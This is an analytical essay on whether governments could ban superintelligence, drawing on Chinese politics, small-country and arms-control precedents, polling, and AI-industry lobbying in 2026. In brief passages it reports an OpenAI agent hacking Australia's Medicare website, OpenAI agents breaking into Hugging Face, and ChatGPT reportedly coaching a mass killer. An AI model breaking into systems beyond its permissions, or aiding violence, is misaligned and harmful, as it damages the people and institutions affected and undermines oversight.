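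Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chips and trade will probably matter more to both of them than AI safety, since their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Whether Beijing would act alone

Several things favour a Chinese ban without a deal. The Party has spent decades making sure that no company, church or army can challenge it, and a superintelligence could be a more dangerous rival than any of them. China has far less advanced computing power than the United States, so a ban may mean giving up a race that it expects to lose. A ban would also make China look responsible while Trump refuses to restrain AI, and that would help it with the developing countries it is trying to lead. If Xi came to believe Yao and Zeng, he could have a law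 within days, while neither Burnham nor any American president could be sure of getting one that quickly.

The reasons against a one-sided ban are stronger, at least for now. It would not stop an American superintelligence, which Beijing would fear more than a Chinese one. It would also give away something China could trade. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes an economist who says that stopping the spiral of American export controls is very important for China, and Washington would value a promise not to build superintelligence much more if China hadn't already made it. China behaved similarly with the treaty banning nuclear tests, which it signed on the same day as the United States in 1996 and which neither country has ratified.

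An exchange therefore seems much more likely than a Chinese ban on its own, although the United States isn't offering one. Trump told the APEC summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. If he changed his mind, China might still go first, because its Standing Committee could pass a ban in an afternoon, while Congress was holding its first hearings. To avoid being bound first, Beijing could make its law take effect only when an American one did.

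China could also pass something like a ban without intending to give anything up. The comprehensive AI law might say that nobody may develop AI that escapes human control. This would put Xi's words into law, place almost no burden on companies today, and arguably meet the definition of a ban. Later regulations would determine whether it restricted anyone, and Beijing could write them as loosely as it liked.

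### How an outsider could tell

China's ban on bitcoin mining was unusually easy to check. Anyone can estimate the bitcoin network's total computing power from public data, so foreigners could see that it had fallen by 38% without relying on Chinese officials. Even so, they missed much of the covert mining for months. An AI ban would be harder to check because there is no public record of training runs.

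Outsiders could look for signs of compliance in the models Chinese companies release. If new models stopped improving at hacking and AI research while American ones kept getting better, the companies would probably be obeying the ban. However, a company could keep its best model to itself. Analysts can use satellite images to find large data centres and estimate how much power they use, but not to tell whether the chips are training a forbidden system or answering users' questions. Military projects would be even harder to detect, and a Chinese law might well exempt them.

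Punishments would be better evidence, because the government gives something up when it imposes them. During the cryptocurrency mining crackdown, the Party expelled Xiao Yi, a senior official in Jiangxi province, accusing him, among other things, of supporting mining companies. If Beijing banned superintelligence and then prosecuted a well-connected executive or closed a favoured laboratory, foreigners would have reason to believe it intended to enforce the ban. That still wouldn't rule out a secret project. Washington would probably want inspectors inside Chinese data centres before it relied on a ban, and Beijing would want the same access to American ones.

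## Countries without frontier AI developers

A country with no frontier AI developer could ban superintelligence without shutting anything down, but none is known to have passed a ban or even introduced a bill for one. If Miotti was right to call Sobel's bill the world's first, no such country had introduced one before September 2026. Bills in small parliaments get little attention abroad, so he could have missed one.

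Countries without frontier AI developers have good reasons to want a ban, because superintelligence would endanger them too and they have no control over the laboratories developing it. Australia faced a milder version of this problem in June, when an OpenAI agent hacked a website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. However, an Australian ban wouldn't have stopped the agent, because an American company had built it.

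Small countries can also legislate quickly. After a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, New Zealand's single-chamber parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons within four weeks, by 119 votes to 1. But that ban followed a massacre at home, whereas a government with no AI laboratory faces little domestic pressure to ban superintelligence. It may also worry about annoying the United States, which supplies most of its AI.

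### Canada's cross-party statement

Canada has come closest to banning superintelligence, although the politicians involved have asked for a treaty, not a Canadian law. The Canadian AI company Cohere sells language models to businesses and isn't at the frontier. ControlAI has briefed more than 120 Canadian lawmakers. Its Canadian statement calls for an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI", which goes much further than its British statement. ControlAI has a similar campaign in Germany, with one named supporter.

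More than 30 MPs and senators backed the statement days before the government published its AI strategy in June, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI lists three Liberal MPs, including former ministers Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, along with four Conservative MPs, an independent MP and four senators. Most of the other supporters are from the Bloc Québécois, a Quebec independence party, because Martin Champoux signed for all its MPs. The Bloc may be the only party in any national parliament to have endorsed a prohibition as a group, but it runs candidates only in Quebec, so it can't form a government.

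Prime Minister Mark Carney has other priorities. When he presented the AI strategy, he said Canada relied too heavily on foreign suppliers and warned that foreign AI platforms could be used against Canadians (Jamaica Gleaner, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used*, 2026). Both concerns are reasons to build more AI in Canada.

In September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Carney then promised that Parliament would address AI safety, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). His government's digital safety bill, C-34, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful conversations and have procedures for users in crisis, but it wouldn't limit how capable a model could become.

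A witness before the House of Commons of Canada suggested that Canada could take a more ambitious role by leading global talks and preparing a treaty that the United States and China might sign "when the crisis hits". This seems a sensible job for a middle power. The Commons industry committee finished its own hearings on AI in June and planned to report in the autumn, as Giuliani (2026) wrote for Mines Action Canada, a landmine campaign group that now also works on autonomous weapons.

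### New Zealand, Ireland, Costa Rica and the Pacific

New Zealand's history makes it an obvious candidate, but no party there is known to have proposed a ban before the general election, which Science Media Centre's *2026 Election Q&A* (2026) listed for 7 November. The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy* reported that the Greens proposed a one-year moratorium on data centre permits. In *Labour will make AI work for New Zealanders* (2026), the opposition New Zealand Labour Party promised "human accountability" for AI and said large data centres should pay for their own renewable energy and grid connections. By contrast, MBIE's *Going for Growth*, a cabinet paper from the National-led government's business ministry, said that New Zealand's AI rules should be no more restrictive than those of comparable rich countries.

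In Ireland, four independent senators introduced a bill on 27 May 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Oireachtas' *Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Bill 2026* (2026) shows that the bill is awaiting its first full debate in the Seanad, the upper house. The bill does not mention superintelligence, but it would be a useful model for a ban on it, because it covers development as well as use, and its list of contents includes public investment, penalties, offences by companies and forfeiture. The government's AI bill only sets up the bodies needed to enforce the EU's AI Act, according to The Anglo-Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill*. Ireland also has more to lose from such a ban than most countries without a frontier developer, because it collects a lot of tax from American technology companies with offices in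 Dublin.

Costa Rica and the Pacific island states would be natural candidates because their governments are used to campaigning against dangers created elsewhere. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, chaired the negotiations for the nuclear ban treaty, and in 2023 hosted a conference at which Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Vanuatu, with about 300,000 people, led the campaign that persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what countries must do about climate change. No bill, motion or ministerial call for a superintelligence ban is known from any of these countries, and nobody seems to have persuaded their governments to take up the issue.

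### What Pope Leo asked for

Pope Leo XIV has written more about AI than any other head of state, but he hasn't asked for a ban on superintelligence. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), and published it ten days later. Its main demand is to "disarm" AI, meaning to free it from military and economic competition. He wants stricter national and international rules for AI companies and more say for ordinary people in how AI develops. He calls regulation alone "insufficient", but writes that disarming AI "does not mean renouncing technology", according to NHPR's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026).

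Leo also wants humans to make all decisions about weapons, and he asks for protection for workers whose jobs are at risk and for young people online, according to Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*. Two other passages are more useful to supporters of a ban. In one, quoted in The Boston Pilot's *Magnifica Humanitas*, he defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" at times, though this is about how quickly people use AI rather than how quickly companies develop it. In the other, he asks for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", which could support a pause but doesn't specify one.

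The Thai newspaper The Nation reported that Pope Leo compared the need to govern AI with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament. That comparison might eventually lead him to support a prohibition, since the Holy See supports a complete ban on nuclear weapons. But an encyclical can't make law for other countries, and Cummins (2026), in *How I Learned to Fear AI*, notes that this one also "lacks the force of a papal bull".

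The pope holds full legislative power in Vatican City, so he could enact the world's first ban on superintelligence by signing it, without a vote. The ban would be largely symbolic because Vatican City has no frontier AI laboratory, but it would come from the leader of 1.4 billion Catholics.

### Belgium and the landmine treaty

On 9 March 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban anti-personnel mines by law. It had once made and exported them, but its main manufacturer had already gone out of business, so the country gave up little beyond its army's stockpile. The aid group Handicap International had campaigned for the law as part of an international coalition that six organisations founded in 1992.

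Other governments soon followed with bans. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting every country to return within 14 months and sign a treaty. In December 1997, 122 of them did, and the Ottawa Convention came into force in March 1999. Belgium's law probably didn't cause this, because the campaign was already growing, but it showed that a NATO member could give up the weapon.

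The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Even so, legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and the number of countries producing them fell from more than 50 to about a dozen. The United States stopped making them in 1997 and has hardly used them since 1991. The treaty deserves only some of the credit, since Congress had stopped American exports in 1992, before Belgium acted. The stigma has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States agreed in 2024 to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty.

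### New Zealand and the American navy

New Zealand lost much more over its nuclear-free policy. It had no nuclear weapons or power stations, but it was allied with the United States and Australia through the ANZUS defence treaty. In February 1985 Prime Minister David Lange's government refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the Americans wouldn't say whether it carried nuclear weapons. The United States ended most joint exercises, reduced intelligence sharing and, in August 1986, suspended its promise to defend New Zealand, but it did not impose trade sanctions. In June 1987 New Zealand's parliament wrote the policy into law, banning nuclear weapons from the country and nuclear-powered ships from its waters.

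Australia kept admitting American warships, and New Zealand's nuclear-free law didn't change American nuclear strategy. President George H. W. Bush took tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships in 1991 in response to the end of the Cold War. But New Zealand kept the law, and the National Party, which had opposed it, accepted it in 1990. In November 2016 an American destroyer visited New Zealand under the rules that the United States had once punished the country for adopting.

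Palau's 1981 constitution banned nuclear weapons unless three-quarters of voters approved an exception. The Pacific island group was then under American administration, and the ban blocked an agreement with the United States that would bring independence and aid but let nuclear-armed ships visit. After repeated referendums fell short of 75%, Palauans lowered the requirement to a simple majority in 1992 and approved the agreement the next year. A small country that wants to ban superintelligence should therefore consider what it needs from the United States, including access to AI models.

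### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows that small countries can bring a treaty into force without the large ones. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, with only the Netherlands against. The Holy See, Guyana and Thailand ratified it on 20 September 2017, the day it opened for signature. None of the three had nuclear weapons to give up. The treaty came into force in January 2021 and now has more than 70 members.

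None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and neither has any NATO member. All nine are keeping and modernising their weapons. The treaty's clearest practical effects have been financial. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced six months after the vote that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, even though the Dutch government had voted against the treaty. In 2020 the United States wrote to countries that had ratified the treaty, urging them to withdraw, so it evidently didn't regard the treaty as completely harmless.

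### Whether a symbolic law can spread

Sceptics say that symbolic laws require no sacrifice and bind nobody. Their best evidence is the nuclear ban treaty, which the countries with nuclear weapons ignored. Supporters reply that stigma and precedent can change what larger states do, and they can point to the landmine treaty, which reduced production and trade even among countries that never signed. New Zealand's nuclear-free law fits neither argument well. The country lost an alliance over the law, which restricted the American navy in New Zealand's ports but didn't change what the navy did elsewhere.

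The campaign against superintelligence is much smaller than the one against landmines, whose coalition included more than 1,000 organisations by 1997. The landmine ban spread partly because campaigners were working in many countries at once. When one country passed a law, campaigners elsewhere could demand the same from their own governments.

Governments also had a negotiation they could join. Existing arms talks worked by consensus, so a few states could block an agreement, and Canada responded by starting separate talks among willing governments. Nobody has opened equivalent talks on superintelligence. Burnham's Manchester Compact is meant for the G20, which also works by consensus and doesn't include New Zealand or Costa Rica. Miotti wants the United States to start with bilateral agreements, which would be quicker to arrange but would leave small states waiting for an invitation.

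The most important condition was that larger states had weak reasons to refuse a ban on mines. Mines were cheap, old-fashioned and dangerous to the soldiers who laid them. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led coalition forces in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. Nuclear-armed states, by contrast, believe that their survival depends on their weapons.

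At present, superintelligence looks more like nuclear weapons than mines. Most countries could give it up easily, but the United States and China have the strongest reasons to refuse, and Trump opposes any global regulation. A treaty would probably attract dozens of countries without AI laboratories and then stall. However, if large states came to agree with Lord Browne that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, wouldn't stay under human command, they would have less reason to refuse a ban than they had to refuse the ban on mines.

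### What a small country's ban could do

A small country could refuse to host the data centres that train advanced models. This would matter most in places with cheap electricity or many existing data centres, such as Iceland, Norway and Ireland, the last of which uses more than a fifth of its electricity on data centres. Companies would build elsewhere, but they would have fewer places to do so if many countries refused. Like the amendment proposed in Ohio, such a law could also block data centres built for other purposes, unless it distinguished training from ordinary use.

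A country without frontier AI developers could also ban public funds from investing in companies that are trying to build superintelligence. Ireland has had a ban like this for cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines since 2008. In Norway, such a rule would cover much more money, because the country's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion, but Norway would also give up more. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while experts reviewed the rules, because the government feared that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. So even a country with no frontier developers may depend on AI companies for its pensions.

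The first law would also give other countries a definition to copy, so its wording would matter. An international agreement of May 1996 covered mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, and campaigners feared that armies would claim their mines had some other primary purpose. The Ottawa Convention dropped the word "primarily". A small country could similarly refine a definition of superintelligence by testing it in its own courts and parliament, although other countries could copy a bad first definition as easily as a good one.

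Finally, a ban could commit the government to support an international treaty, as the British draft would. This may be the most useful thing a small country can do, because each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty, although most nuclear-armed states opposed it. Small countries could similarly start talks on superintelligence without waiting for the United States or China to agree.

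## Public support for a ban in different countries

A ban on superintelligence is more popular with voters than with their governments. Most people in the United States and Britain say yes when polled on whether to prohibit it. However, far fewer Americans choose to stop AI development when slowing it down is also an option, and most voters probably care more about other issues.

### Worry, regulation and prohibition

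Someone can worry about AI without wanting to regulate it, or want to regulate it without wanting to ban superintelligence, so a poll on one of these attitudes is weak evidence about the others.

Many Americans worry about AI, but much of that worry has little to do with superintelligence. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of US adults rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. When Pew asked those who rated the risks as high for their main reason, the most common answer, from 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and relationships. Only 17% of them, or about one in ten US adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI.

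That was before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by the end of September 2026, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In Britain, King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects. A ban on superintelligence would do little about scams, and employers could still replace workers with today's AI.

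Support for regulation is broader than support for any kind of ban. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including most Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Britain, the research institute NatCen reported that 72% supported laws on the use of AI.

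### What Americans say about a ban

The best-known American poll on superintelligence accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter of October 2025. The pollster described "superhuman AI" as far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% said nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or nobody ever should. In the full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30% chose "never", so the other 34% would allow superintelligence once it was proven safe. Both groups could have signed the institute's letter, which sets a similar condition for development. Only the 30% clearly wanted a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar later proposed.

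The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized the result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", according to Fortune (2025). He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. That would include people who weren't sure and people who were happy for companies to proceed in the normal way.

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about current AI. Among the highest scorers, 72% wanted to wait for proof of safety or never build superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. This suggests that fear of the technology is not limited to people who know little about it. But supporters of building superhuman AI were more likely than average to work in technology or call themselves experts.

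Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked US voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal in September 2026, before the sponsors had released the bill's text. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. This is the best American evidence of support for a legal ban, but the question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so some supporters may have wanted only the pause.

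Another Bryson Gillette poll, at the end of that month, asked about superintelligence without mentioning a bill, defining it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it. This is lower than support for the bill, which is a little surprising because people can oppose a technology without wanting to imprison those who build it. The result may be lower because the question didn't offer a pause or a sponsor's plan to approve.

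Other polls that month covered AI development in general. Politico's poll found that 48% supported a pause, which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes as applying to "more advanced AI models". A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 55% thought slowing down would be good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. The table compares the main American results.

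| Pollster | Sample and date | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | When to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once proven safe |
| Same poll | Same sample | An immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% support |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | The Sanders and Casar pause and ban | 68% support, 25% oppose |
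| Public First for Politico | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause or continue AI development | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| YouGov for CBS News | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September 2026 | The pace of AI development | Most say slow down, very few say stop |
| Ipsos for Reuters | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September 2026 | Whether slowing AI would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, published 30 September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
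| Bryson Gillette | 1,000 registered voters, end of September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

### How the choices change the answer

Two of these questions are about nearly the same policy, but one got more than twice as much support. In 2025, 64% of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. In 2026, Quinnipiac asked what American companies should do, and only 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The summer's accidents should have made a halt more popular, so a change of opinion is unlikely to explain the drop.

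The more likely explanation is that Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, and 47% chose it. The 2025 poll asked about each approach separately and let people support several. In that poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. Many of them probably wanted more caution but had no firm view on what form it should take. A legislator might satisfy most of them by offering strict testing instead of a ban.

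Extra detail in a question can also change the result. In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that a more detailed version of the question still got 72% for slowing down, but support for speeding up rose to 15%. The added support seems to have come from people who had no opinion before.

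Most American voters prefer careful AI development even when a poll mentions competition with China. In May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). That December, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that about eight in ten voters still preferred care when the alternative was to advance rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% thought safe development was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world.

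CBS, however, found that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China. Many people evidently want both safety and a lead over China, and a poll that makes them choose between the two can't show this. A US-only ban would give up part of that lead. None of these polls asked whether the United States should stop if China continued, and support for a ban would probably be lower if one did.

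### The figures from late 2026 and the split by party

After the November elections, Wiblin said that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. He also said that four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. He did not name a pollster for these figures.

The first figures probably come from YouGov's regular polls for *The Economist*. In one of these, 71% of respondents answered "too fast" and 2% "too slowly" (YouGov, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported similar results, as did an AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). None of the polls below found exactly 67%, so Wiblin may have used another of the YouGov polls.

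| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | "Too fast" among Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | – | – | – |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 77% | 69% | 68% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 63% | 24% | 2% | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | About 75% | – | About 50% |

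The apparent fall after early May may not be real. The answers in the early May poll add up to 100%, which suggests that people couldn't say they were unsure. But in the later YouGov polls, about one in ten people chose none of the three answers.

The second figure almost certainly comes from a survey that Gallup ran in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to lead in technology. In it, 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, said the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This is strong evidence of public support for regulation, and the sponsor had no obvious interest in a ban. But some people were probably thinking about their personal data, and the question did not ask about stopping any AI development.

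Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart. In the YouGov polls, Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" in early May and 12 points more likely in July. The gap was about 25 points in AP-NORC's September poll, although the change of pollster could explain some of the increase. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks very serious. Trump's opposition to limits may have persuaded some of his supporters.

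Republican voters agree with Trump less than Republicans in Congress might assume. In the Politico poll, 44% of his 2024 voters wanted to pause AI development and 40% wanted to continue, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Among Kamala Harris's voters, 58% wanted a pause and 28% did not. Data for Progress found that 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders and Casar proposal, compared with 72% of Democrats. A Republican senator who voted for a pause would therefore risk more trouble with the president than with voters.

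### Britain

The main British evidence is a poll of 2,344 adults that YouGov conducted for ControlAI on 16 and 17 January 2025. In ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, 63% supported prohibiting AI that could recursively improve itself, and 75% supported prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment. A law against automated AI research, which Burnham could plausibly accept as a compromise, might therefore be at least as popular as Sobel's full ban.

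Safety rules were more popular than any of these prohibitions. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 87% of respondents would make developers prove their systems are safe before releasing them. Only 9% trusted tech company heads to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

ControlAI campaigns for a ban, and its summary of the poll doesn't give the full questions. Given a choice between a ban and compulsory testing, respondents might well have preferred testing, as many Americans preferred slowing down to stopping. The poll also came 18 months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so support for a ban may have grown since.

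The similar figures for Britain (60%) and the United States (64%) don't show that the two countries agree. The American figure includes people who would allow superintelligence once it was safe, while the British question was about prohibiting AI smarter than humans.

### The European Union and China

Large international surveys can compare worry or optimism about AI across countries because they ask the same questions everywhere. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned, but only 16% of South Koreans were. Italians were the most concerned of any EU nationality in the survey. In the EU's 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 84% said AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. A European politician could use these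 answers to defend the AI Act, but they give almost no indication of whether people would support a ban on superintelligence.

People in China are much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. In a study by the accountancy firm KPMG, which Axios reported in 2023, 86% of people in China were confident that their government could regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain.

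Sampling may explain part of the difference. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the country's population as a whole. They have probably gained more than most from new technology.

Fear of the authorities is a bigger problem for questions about the government. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this with list experiments, in which people see several statements and say only how many they agree with. Some people get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. Researchers estimate support for that statement by comparing the two groups' averages, so nobody has to reveal their view of it. When asked directly, more than 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party. The list experiments gave estimates of 50% to 70%.

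The 86% confidence in China's regulation of AI could be inflated in the same way. Calling AI products useful is much less risky, so most of that optimism is probably real. But people who like AI products such as translation apps may still not want an AI that nobody can control.

Public opinion sometimes matters in China too. The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities, though the spread of the virus had already made the policy hard to keep. Similar pressure for a ban on superintelligence seems unlikely, since most Chinese people appear to like AI, but Xi could pass a ban without public pressure.

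### Whether voters care enough

AI was a minor issue for American voters at the start of 2026. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Even so, 69% in the same research thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful.

AI mattered more to voters by the November elections. Wiblin thinks it was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing to the Democrats, but this is his own estimate. The NBC exit poll, which asked about AI and data centres together, is better evidence that voters cared, but it doesn't show that either issue changed anyone's vote. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet few thought either party was better on the issue. Voters who want a ban will find it hard to reward or punish anybody unless one party clearly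 supports it.

Popular laws often fail because a minority strongly opposes them. After a gunman murdered 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. The following April, a bill to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Opponents of gun control were fewer than supporters, but many of them voted on that issue alone. A US ban on superintelligence has less public support than background checks had, and would also need 60 Senate votes.

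British governments can also ignore or defy majority opinion. Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965, although most people wanted to keep it. Majority support in polls won't make Burnham pass a ban as long as few people vote based on a party's superintelligence policy.

California is different because its voters can pass a law themselves, but early polls can mislead even there. In September 2012, about 61% of the state's voters supported Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically modified food. Food and chemical companies then spent about $46 million campaigning against it, and it lost in November with 48.6% of the vote.

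## AI companies' lobbying and political spending

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on American politics in 2025 and 2026, but hardly any of the money was spent for or against a ban on superintelligence. People who profit from AI funded both the side that wanted light federal rules and the side that wanted stricter ones. In Brussels, London and Beijing, companies rely more on access to officials than on election spending, so their influence is harder to measure.

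### The two American election networks

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The best-known one in AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports a single set of light national rules instead of state laws. It says it raised $125 million that year. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. The network has a Democratic committee called Think Big, a Republican one called American Mission, and a non-profit that can advertise on issues without naming its donors.

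Leading the Future copied its methods from the cryptocurrency industry, which succeeded in the 2024 elections. The group's advertisements cover subjects such as immigration and the economy and may not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Voters might therefore never learn that the AI industry paid for the advertisements.

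The main network on the other side, Public First, supports candidates who want more oversight of AI. Its fundraising arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic is itself trying to build more powerful AI.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). CNBC's count of election filings found about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that want stronger safeguards, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The count stopped on 20 October and covered only federal candidates, which probably explains most of the difference.

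Meta concentrated on state politics. By February 2026 it had announced $20 million for a California committee and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project, the Los Angeles Times reported. Meta may have spent more or less than it announced, but the plans show that it took state laws seriously well before anyone proposed that California cap automated AI research.

### What the money achieved

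Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and at least 41 won. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. Leading the Future's record looks better than it was because many of its candidates had safe seats. The table shows some of the contests in which the networks or their allies spent the most or opposed each other.

| Contest | Spending for lighter rules | Spending for stricter rules | Result |
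|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.3 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost, 35% to 39% |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican | None reported | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th district | $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, in his primary | About $1.6 million to help Scott Singer in the Republican primary | Moskowitz beat Singer |
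| North Carolina, Democratic primary | None reported | More than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| California, Scott Wiener's House race | None reported | $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener | Wiener won |

Bores wrote New York's AI safety law, and his defeat in June was Leading the Future's best-known success. But his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, so his defeat is weak evidence that money decided the race. The attack on him also cost the network donations. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI's employees, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

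The general election went worse for the industry. Despite the $4.8 million, Graham lost in South Carolina, which had voted for Trump by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). By then both networks had mostly stopped spending directly on candidates. An analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

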